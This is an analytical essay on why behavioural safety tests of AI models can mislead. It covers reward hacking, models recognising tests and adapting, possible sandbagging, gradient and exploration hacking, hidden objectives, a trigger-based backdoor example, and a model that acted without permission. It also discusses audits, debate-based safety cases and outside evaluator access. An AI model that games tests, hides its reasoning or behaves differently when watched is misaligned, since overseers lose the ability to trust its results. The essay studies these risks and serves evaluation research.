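Each way of counting also relies on an assumption. Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model succeeds within the rules, but it may underestimate its ability, since a model that cheats might have been able to do the task properly. Discarding cheating attempts would be fair if the model cheated at random, but it makes the model look more capable than it is if the model mostly cheats on tasks it can't otherwise do. Counting them as successes measures how often the model gets past the scoring system, which matters for security but isn't programming skill.

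METR's usual method therefore judges a result partly by how the model reached it. "Process" here means the steps the model takes during a task, not the learning procedure or the mechanism inside the network. An evaluator can often read these steps in a record of the run, but undetected cheating still counts as success under all three methods.

METR says none of the three numbers is a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. It instead used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a cheating rate describes a model in a particular test. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says it didn't change any conclusions as a result.

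METR found the openness of the misbehaviour partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. METR might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since those models could have learned to avoid detection. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that the company Gray Swan found reward hacking in 0.8 per cent of tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, a later OpenAI model, and 62.8 per cent of tests of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Astra's low rate across 25 test scenarios would be weaker evidence about ordinary use if the model could recognise the scenarios as tests.

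### Measuring evaluation awareness

Developers now regularly report signs that models recognise when they are being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that evaluation awareness had risen from 2 to 20.6 per cent during one experimental training run. A month later, Anthropic withheld the full results of a set of tests that placed Claude Haiku 4.5 in extreme situations such as blackmail. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic explained that the model had often mentioned being tested, and that the company didn't trust the results to show what the model would do in a real situation.

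Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly as much as US models within a few months.

Evaluators can look for awareness of being tested in a model's written reasoning or in its internal signals, and the two can give very different figures. *Evaluation Awareness*, by hugobowne, summarises Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model. In about 29 per cent of transcripts, internal signals suggested that the model was considering whether it was being tested.

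| Evidence of awareness | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Unclear | 9.4% |
| Internal signals only | 6.5% |
| Written text only | 0.8% |
| Both | 0.3% |

Clear signs of awareness appeared in 7.6 per cent of turns, but someone who read only the text would have found them in 1.1 per cent. A rate per turn can't be compared directly with a rate per transcript. If 6.8 per cent of turns showed internal signs, independently of each other, about 30 per cent of five-turn conversations would include at least one.

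Two measures can disagree about which model is more aware of being tested. According to *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on that model's system card (the safety report that a developer publishes with a model), Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned being tested more often than other recent Anthropic models. Petri, an automated auditing tool, gave the opposite result, and Anthropic seemed confident that Petri was wrong. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that the card underestimates awareness. It adds that most of the evaluators came from the same family of models, so their agreement may only reflect shared assumptions. Models from one family can still make different mistakes, though, so the check is not entirely circular.

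OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) distinguishes "verbalized metagaming", in which a model's written reasoning considers how someone will grade, reward or monitor it, from "oversight gaming", in which the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the test result is supposed to mean. A model that notices a test but behaves as it would have anyway is only metagaming, and its result may still be informative.

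Forkast reports that Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's samples with the model set to reason at length. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's card for the later model, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. These results come from different tests, so they can't be combined with the 20.6 per cent from 2025 into one trend. OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. If the same is true of thoughts about being tested, a count based on that text could fall even if the model recognised just as many tests.

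### How awareness could distort a safety result

According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), a model that notices a test may give the answers evaluators expect instead of behaving as it would in daily use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of cases where it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. If it recognises 41 per cent of test cases, evaluators will measure misbehaviour in 2.95 per cent. If its successor recognises 80 per cent and is otherwise the same, they will measure 1 per cent. The successor looks safer, but both models would misbehave in 5 per cent of ordinary requests if neither mistook those requests for tests.

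This calculation assumes that awareness causes the better behaviour. Evaluators can't confirm that by comparing cases where a model mentions a test with cases where it doesn't. An extreme scenario, such as an opportunity for blackmail, may look more like a test and also make the model more cautious for reasons unrelated to testing. Awareness and good behaviour would then occur together even if neither affected the other.

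On OpenAI's tests of biological knowledge relevant to weapons, GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor at one level of risk and slightly better at a higher one. Among outside evaluators, Sequitur Research found large improvements, while SecureBio found both gains and losses. The commentator thezvi thinks the best explanation is that the model detected the tests and was less inclined to do well. Differences between the evaluators' questions, or a real loss of ability in some areas, would also fit the results. To tell these explanations apart, an evaluator would have to give the model the same questions with and without signs of a test.

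## What safety evaluations should examine

Safety evaluators usually want to make claims about untested inputs, and some of these claims are much easier to support than others. If a model writes a working computer virus during a test, the evaluator knows that it can, but a model that refuses may still be able to, and its refusal may be weak evidence of what it would do for other users later. In 2023 Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher at Anthropic, distinguished capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do, from alignment evaluations, which measure what it tends to do by default. He argued that behavioural evaluations could remain reliable for capabilities, but that evaluating alignment would eventually require other methods.

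### When to trust a test of behaviour

Hubinger asked what has to be true for each kind of evaluation to give a reliable answer.

| What the evaluator does | What it can measure | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the model tasks and records its responses | Capability or alignment | The model doesn't respond differently because it has recognised a test |
| Trains the model on the task with rewards, then tests it | Capability | The model doesn't avoid the actions that would earn a reward ("exploration hacking") |
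| Trains the model on worked examples of the task, then tests it | Capability | The model can't influence how training changes its weights ("gradient hacking") |
| Checks how well the developer understands the model | Alignment | Hubinger had no answer yet |

A developer who suspects that a model could answer chemistry questions better than it does can fine-tune it on chemistry questions with correct answers. Every wrong answer then raises the training error, so gradient descent tends to remove whatever is keeping the model from answering correctly. To prevent this, the model would have to predict how training will change it and arrange its computations accordingly. Hubinger thinks this will be very difficult until models are far more capable than people.

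Training with rewards is less reliable, because it can only reinforce actions the model takes. If the model never produces a good answer, there is nothing to reward. Evaluators still need this method for tasks they can grade but can't demonstrate.

Neither method works for a hidden tendency. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test already gives the responses that training rewards, so gradient descent has no error to correct.

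Evaluators also can't always disguise a test. Checking that 7,919 × 7,927 = 62,773,913 takes seconds, but finding the two factors from the product takes longer, and nobody has published the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. In an example that Hubinger takes from Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, a model misbehaves only after it sees those factors. Today's evaluators couldn't write a test that exposes this behaviour, so no set of ordinary tests could rule it out. The example doesn't show that the danger is likely, because such a model would also behave well in almost all present-day use.

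### Asking developers what they trained and why

Hubinger would instead evaluate the developer's understanding of the model as well as the model's behaviour. The developer would have to show what kind of model its training had produced and why. He would tighten this requirement as models became more capable, and would keep behavioural tests to catch many kinds of failure. He reasons that looking for deception in a finished model may mean competing with a very capable system that is trying to avoid detection, while preventing deception from developing need not.

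In 2021 he had already proposed a two-part format for this kind of explanation, which he called a training story. The training goal describes the mechanism the developer wants the model to have and why that mechanism would be desirable. The training rationale explains why the learning procedure should produce it. Other mechanisms can fit the training data equally well, so the rationale also has to explain why training would lead to the intended one instead.

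The goal for the hospital's Covid network might be to recognise signs of the disease in the lungs. The rationale would fail at the last step, because nothing in the training favours the lungs over the space above the shoulders. Having to write this down would give a developer a reason to compare the two image collections before training.

A training story therefore covers both meanings of "process", since its goal concerns the mechanism and its rationale concerns the learning procedure. But a plausible story can be false. Before 2025, a developer could reasonably have predicted that fine-tuning a model on insecure code would make it write insecure code, but she would have missed the emergent misalignment that came with it.

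### The lack of an agreed measure

The most serious objection to evaluating understanding is that there is no agreed way to measure it, as Hubinger acknowledged. He wanted a measure that doesn't favour one research method and that requires enough understanding to reveal dangerous failures. He considered several candidates and found each insufficient.

Predicting a model's behaviour is an obvious test for a safety evaluation, and knowledge of mechanisms has helped researchers predict when models will answer wrongly. But when catastrophic behaviour is very rare, a forecaster who always predicts good behaviour will nearly always be right, so high accuracy doesn't show that a forecaster can predict catastrophic behaviour.

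Another candidate is causal scrubbing, which tests explanations of a network's mechanism. Researchers replace the internal signals that should be irrelevant if an explanation is correct, and check whether the behaviour stays the same. An explanation in which every part of the network matters for every behaviour passes easily, because it leaves nothing to replace.

A developer could also show that she knows where a behaviour came from if she can remove it by changing the training data, without adding corrective examples. This would be good evidence about the learning procedure, but retraining a leading model for each demonstration would cost too much.

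In an auditing game, one team deliberately gives a model a fault and other teams try to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a game in 2025. They trained a language model to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Its training data included documents describing supposed errors, such as reward models giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate in them. The trained model's hidden objective was to do whatever it had learned would score well with reward models, so it added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong.

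Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the objective by combining interpretability tools, searches of the data and tests of behaviour. The fourth could only query the model and didn't find the objective.

This is direct evidence that an auditor benefits from seeing more than outputs, but it comes from only four teams. If access had made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there was a 25 per cent chance that it would be the team with only query access. The successful teams had both the data and the internals, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. The researchers had also created the objective by adding documents about it, which left evidence in the data. An objective that developed by accident might not leave such evidence.

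### Two models that pass the same tests

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, puts the limits of behavioural evaluation in the form of a theorem. A set of tests covers some finite collection of interactions, written H_E, out of all the interactions a model could have. The model chooses its response from the conversation so far and from any cues that are correlated with being tested. The theorem has three assumptions:

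- The evaluator sees behaviour only within H_E.
- The possible models include some whose behaviour depends on the cues.
- At least two possible models behave identically throughout H_E but differently elsewhere.

Therefore, no test of behaviour within H_E can distinguish those two models. The probability of a test transcript depends on the evaluator's inputs and the model's response probabilities. If two models have the same response probabilities in every tested situation, each possible transcript has the same probability for both, so no method of scoring transcripts can tell them apart.

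The argument depends mostly on the third assumption. Without the cues, this would be the lamp example with more switches. The cues undermine the usual remedy, which is to run more tests on cases like those the model will handle in use. If the tests always contain something that identifies them as tests, they aren't like those cases, and adding more of the same kind doesn't help.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with an agent that has to cross a grid containing lava. Blue guardrails surround the safe bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but only half the time in deployment. One agent always avoids the lava. Another relies on the guardrails to find its way and fails without them. A third prefers short routes and takes a risky shortcut whenever the guardrails are missing. All three can pass every test, although only the first is safe. The other two fail for different reasons, and the theorem applies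 to both, so it doesn't depend on an intention to deceive.

A further result limits how different a model's behaviour can be in tests and in use:

V ≤ √(2 × I)

V is the largest difference in the probability of any kind of response. I is the information the cues carry about whether an interaction is a test, measured with natural logarithms and treating tests and use as equally likely beforehand. It ranges from zero, when the cues reveal nothing, to 0.69, when they always reveal a test. In the lava example, I is about 0.22 and the bound is 66 percentage points, but the agent that takes the shortcut when guardrails are missing differs in 50 per cent of cases.

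This suggests making tests look more like ordinary use, but the resemblance would have to be very close for the bound to give a strong guarantee. If the cues carry only 0.005 units of information, a harmful response that never occurs in tests could still occur up to 10 per cent of the time in use. Guaranteeing a difference of at most 0.1 percentage points would require the cues to carry no more than 0.0000005 units.

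As a demonstration, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small language model to comply when a prompt clearly signalled a test and to behave differently when the signal was less explicit.

Santos-Grueiro accepts that behavioural tests can find failures, measure how a model responds to known disturbances and estimate how often it complies under the conditions tested. He also says that his result isn't a universal impossibility theorem, and that it leaves open cases where an inductive bias determines how the model behaves outside those conditions. This exception matters because the theorem establishes only that an unsafe model could pass the tests. Evidence about the learning procedure bears on how often training produces such a model.

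### The case for relying on behaviour

*To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, describes a practical difficulty with relying on a model's internals. Suppose an interpretability tool indicates that a proposed action would have terrible consequences and that this is unlikely to be an accident, but the people responsible can't see how the action would cause any harm, even after someone explains it. Redwood Research doubts that a company would withdraw a valuable model on that basis, even if the tool had strong theoretical and experimental support.

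This argument is about what will persuade people, not what is true or well supported. Persuasion still matters for safety, because an evaluation prevents little if nobody acts on it. Redwood Research also sees several other uses for internal evidence. A tool could lead evaluators to an input on which the model visibly misbehaves, though an overly aggressive search might make any model look bad. If a model has already sabotaged work, its internal signals might help show whether it did so deliberately. Developers could use a good detector to compare ways of preventing misalignment.

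OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra fits this view. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026), the model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests and was less honest with users about its actions. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a report that it also continued with tasks without asking for permission and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. So ordinary test results were enough to stop a planned release. But because the model failed its tests, the case doesn't address Hubinger's worry about models that pass.

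The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a more general case for studying behaviour. People learn whom to trust mostly by observing what others do, because nobody can read another person's brain in enough detail. Researchers can study an AI model's behaviour much more thoroughly, by running the same model on a huge number of inputs, changing one detail at a time, and repeating the tests after each change to its training. Carlsmith thinks this could support a science of AI psychology, with concepts that predict behaviour at least as well as "integrity" or "narcissism" do for people.

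Much of the behavioural evidence he has in mind would also count under the process standard. Researchers can learn what a learning procedure tends to produce by comparing how behaviour changes across different kinds of training, even if they never look inside a model.

Carlsmith calls the hardest remaining problem "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers can't safely give a model a real opportunity to take over a company's computers to see whether it would. They have to infer this from its behaviour in harmless situations, which become fewer as models become more capable. Carlsmith notes that such inferences can succeed. For example, he is confident that his best friend Bob wouldn't kill him if he had the chance, although Bob has never had one.

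That example arguably depends on more than Bob's behaviour. Bob grew up among other people, and there is a long record of how people like him treat their friends when nobody is watching. There is no comparable record for a new kind of model, so we have less background evidence for interpreting its behaviour.

When failures are recoverable, developers can learn from them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work for long periods, which failed during limited internal use in ways that the existing evaluations hadn't covered. The company suspended access, used the failures to design new evaluations, and restored limited access after adding monitoring and further training. This is a good way to improve evaluations, but developers can't use it for failures that would be catastrophic the first time.

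Internal evidence has a similar weakness. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), expert reviewers criticised companies' reliance on interpretability and on monitoring models' written reasoning because "detection is not prevention". Finding that a model has a dangerous objective doesn't by itself give developers a way to train a model without it.

### What a pass adds to a good record

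An invented calculation shows how knowledge of a learning procedure and a test result can work together. Call a model sound if it would behave acceptably in use. Suppose that 95 per cent of the models from a certain procedure are sound, that a sound model passes a safety test 99 per cent of the time, and that an unsound one passes half the time. The probability that a model is sound, given that it passed, is

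(0.95 × 0.99) / (0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.50) = 0.9405 / 0.9655

or about 97 per cent. If unsound models recognise the test and always pass, the 0.50 becomes 1 and the answer is about 95 per cent, the same as before the test. All the support for the model then comes from knowledge of the procedure.

| Sound models from the procedure | Unsound models that pass | Probability of soundness after a pass |
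|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50% | 97.4% |
| 95% | 100% | 95.0% |
| 50% | 50% | 66.4% |
| 50% | 100% | 49.7% |

A failure can be much more informative than a pass. In the first row, a model has a 5 per cent chance of being unsound before the test and a 72 per cent chance after failing it. A test that many unsound models pass can therefore still be worth running.

The 95 per cent figure is hard to establish because someone has to identify which of a procedure's models are sound. If the only available check is a test that every unsound model passes, a procedure that produced only unsound models would have a perfect record. The developer would be like Roxanne, the driver who checked her fuel gauge against itself. The record has to come from another source, such as long experience of use, audits of the models' internals or experiments in which researchers know what they trained into each model.

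Sample size is also a problem. No company trains its largest model 20 times in the same way. Even if one did, and somehow established that 19 of the 20 models were sound, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the procedure's success rate would run from about 75 to 99.9 per cent.

Companies can train smaller models instead. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was keeping its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it used smaller training runs and evaluations to assess how the models behaved. Smaller runs give a company evidence about the training procedure before the expensive run begins. The value of that evidence depends on whether small runs resemble large ones in the respects that matter. If only larger models can recognise a test, a company won't learn from small runs how that ability affects the results.

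### A safety case based on training

A safety case has to bring such evidence together in one argument. Most early proposals for AI safety cases relied on evaluation results, for instance to argue that a model wasn't capable of causing a disaster. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) instead uses theory about training as its central evidence. It sets out what a developer would need to establish about a hypothetical system, including several things that nobody can yet establish.

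The imagined model does AI research inside a company, slightly better than human researchers do. One copy advises staff but can't run code. Another works in a data centre with no outside connection. It receives a question, works for perhaps 12 hours, and returns something like a research paper, after which the company resets the data centre. The danger is that the model might sabotage research, for example by returning false results that people can't recognise as false.

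Developers would train the model by having two copies of it, a prover and an estimator, debate each other. The prover breaks its answer into smaller claims, and the estimator assigns a probability to each. A simulated human judge settles a small question at the end of one line of argument, and both copies receive rewards based on the result. Developers would hope that honest answers earn the most reward, even when the original question is too hard for a person to judge.

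The argument then has four main claims:

1. Training has approximately reached a global equilibrium of the debate game, in which neither copy could do much better by playing differently.
2. In any such equilibrium, the model makes mistakes in no more than a small share of cases, written ε′.
3. During use, the share of mistakes stays below a slightly higher limit, ε, because the developer goes on training the model with the same debates.
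4. The model can't cause an unacceptable outcome while its error rate is no higher than ε.

People can't judge the answers, so checking them can't provide evidence for the second claim. Buhl and colleagues compare the debate to a hypothetical process, impractical to run, that would examine every possible argument and counterargument and ask a human judge about each. A developer would have to prove that the debate gives nearly the same answers as this process, and argue separately that the process usually finds the truth. They liken the debate to a game of Go between strong players, which is evidence about which moves were best even though it follows only one of countless possible sequences.

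The third and fourth claims depend on the stakes being low. Let ρ be the most that any one decision can cost, *k* the delay before the developer retrains the model, and T the total number of decisions. With a perfect training objective, the total loss compared with an aligned model is at most proportional to

ρ × *k* × √T

If ρ is 1, *k* is 10 and the constant of proportionality is 1, the average loss per decision could be 0.1 units after 10,000 decisions. After a million, it could be 0.01, for a total loss of 10,000 units, so continued training gradually reduces the average loss. But if a single decision could destroy the company, ρ would be enormous and the guarantee would be useless. Buhl and colleagues also assume that all the remaining mistakes could be part of a coordinated plan, so the developer has to show that even then there would be too few of them to cause serious harm.

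The largest gap is in the first claim. If a model never tries certain arguments, training can't reinforce them and might settle at a point that looks like an equilibrium. Ruling this out requires what Buhl and colleagues call an exploration guarantee, and they say nobody knows how to get a robust one. One suggestion is to keep training one debater while leaving the other unchanged. If the unchanged debater's reward hardly falls, it probably wasn't holding back good arguments. They leave other evidence to be filled in, including evidence that small changes in the judges' probabilities wouldn't alter the final answer. They also expect human judgements without systematic errors to be hard to get.

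They conclude that a strong argument of this kind isn't possible yet, but that it might become part of a good safety case when combined with behavioural tests and studies of the model's internals. Combining arguments helps more when their weaknesses are separate. When two arguments each have a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1 per cent if they are independent, but 10 per cent if the same hidden fault would defeat both.

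Even as a sketch, the exercise is useful because it breaks "the training was good" into claims that someone could dispute one by one. It also shows that an argument from the process standard needs a great deal of outside support, such as an exploration guarantee, without which the theory may not describe the training run that actually happened.

### What developers now document

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, compare alignment safety cases with those in industries that have long used them. They criticise alignment researchers for treating the safety case as something to write after development. By then, the developer has already made the choices that determine what the model learned, and changing them means paying to train the model again.

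In September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines that partly address this criticism. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, developers should submit a safety case before they start reinforcement learning on a leading model. Several senior managers should review it, and any one of them should be able to stop the run. Developers should also be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model's outputs, for example as training data for another model, so that they can undo the effects.

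According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines recommend that developers review their training datasets, partly by hand, and avoid rewarding models that exploit faults in their tasks. Developers should also track whether models recognise when they are being tested, and set a level at which work must stop. Automatic graders shouldn't see a model's written reasoning, because rewarding acceptable reasoning could teach the model to leave out concerning parts.

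These recommendations concern what the training rewards, so they could prevent some faults that a test of the finished model would miss. But they cover only reinforcement learning, not the earlier training or the model's use. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult. The outside commentator thezvi thought the full plan would be a great improvement if the company carried it out, but wasn't sure it would be enough.

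By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release. During research the company relies more on isolating and monitoring models, because it is less certain how they will behave. Testing at each stage helps because an early version may be less able than the finished model to recognise a test. But most of this is still evidence from behaviour, and it becomes evidence about the training procedure only if someone uses it to explain what the training is doing.

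The EU AI Act also requires companies that provide general-purpose models to keep technical documentation on training and give it to the authorities on request. The documentation must describe the training methods, the main design choices, and the reasons and assumptions behind those choices. It must also cover what the model is designed to optimise, where the data came from and how the provider selected them. For models that the Act classes as posing a systemic risk, it must also include details of the evaluations. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models in this class that the company has released, and in some cases to models it uses only internally.

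A provider that records its reasons and assumptions has written part of a training story. The Act doesn't require the provider to show that the assumptions were correct or that anyone could have used them to predict the model's behaviour, so a regulator could receive complete documentation for a model that nobody understands. The documents are still useful when something goes wrong, because an investigator can compare what the provider expected with what happened.

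### Giving outsiders access

An outside evaluator can check claims about training only if she can see the relevant records. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (which examines how companies test their models) and Goodfire (which specialises in interpretability). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors can receive intermediate versions of models, source code, training data and evaluation results, depending on what each assessment needs.

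Apollo's assignment is notable for covering several kinds of evidence at once. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the four claims it will assess:

- Training didn't reward models for working against their developers.
- Demanding tests don't bring out such behaviour.
- Models haven't attempted it during internal use.
- If a model reasoned about it, monitors would notice.

An assessor could find support for the second and third claims even though the first is false. This mismatch would be a warning that the tests or the monitoring might have missed something, and it would be harder to notice in an evaluation that examined only outputs.

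The access has limits. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and can choose which employees Apollo speaks to. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but OpenAI also concedes in its own announcement that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR had proposed. METR will examine one large reinforcement-learning run. According to thezvi, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential details from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. He adds that Apollo can explain how the omissions affect its conclusions.

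Letting a company choose what evaluators can examine creates the same problem as letting it choose the test set. If the company selects the training run, the records and the people interviewed, a favourable finding applies only to that selection. METR has said that outside researchers would ideally have about as much access to code and systems as an employee studying the same questions.

Evaluators need time and tools to study training records, as well as access to them. Mother Jones reports that three outside researchers who investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents spent a total of six days at the company. They had so much material to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

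### Matching the evidence to the claim

Some proposed rules depend on measuring capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes a proposal by OpenAI's leaders that companies should have to prove their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass an agreed capability level. The leaders suggest basing these levels on perplexity and other evaluations.

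Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three words that actually come next, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is its inverse, 4. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.

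Even a perfect measure of this kind would measure only capability. Two models could predict text equally well and differ completely in what they do when nobody seems to be watching. The proposal allows for this by calling for evidence, at the first level, that people can still monitor how the model operates. InfoCom says OpenAI chose this criterion because it has found that more capable models are harder to monitor.

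The table applies the same principle to claims that evaluators might make in a safety evaluation. The claim that a model can't do something needs its own row because a model may fail once at a task it is able to do, whereas a single success proves the ability.

| Claim | Evidence from outputs | Evidence about training or mechanism | How the claim could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: the model can do a task | A success that someone has verified | A check that the model hadn't memorised the answer | The model cheated and nobody noticed |
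| Capability: the model can't do a task | Repeated failures, including after fine-tuning on the task | Reasons to think that the model couldn't resist the fine-tuning | Better tools or instructions make the task possible |
| Tendency: the model rarely causes a certain harm in ordinary use | A low rate on requests that resemble real ones, with and without signs of a test | Records of what training rewarded, and internal signals of test recognition | Tests differ from use in a way that the model detects, or the harm is too rare to appear in them |
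| Behaviour under distribution shift: the model will act acceptably in conditions that nobody has tested | Tests on varied conditions, including cues taken from the training data | Reasons why training would favour the intended rule, and evidence that the mechanism suits the new conditions | The account of the training is mistaken, or the new conditions involve a different mechanism |
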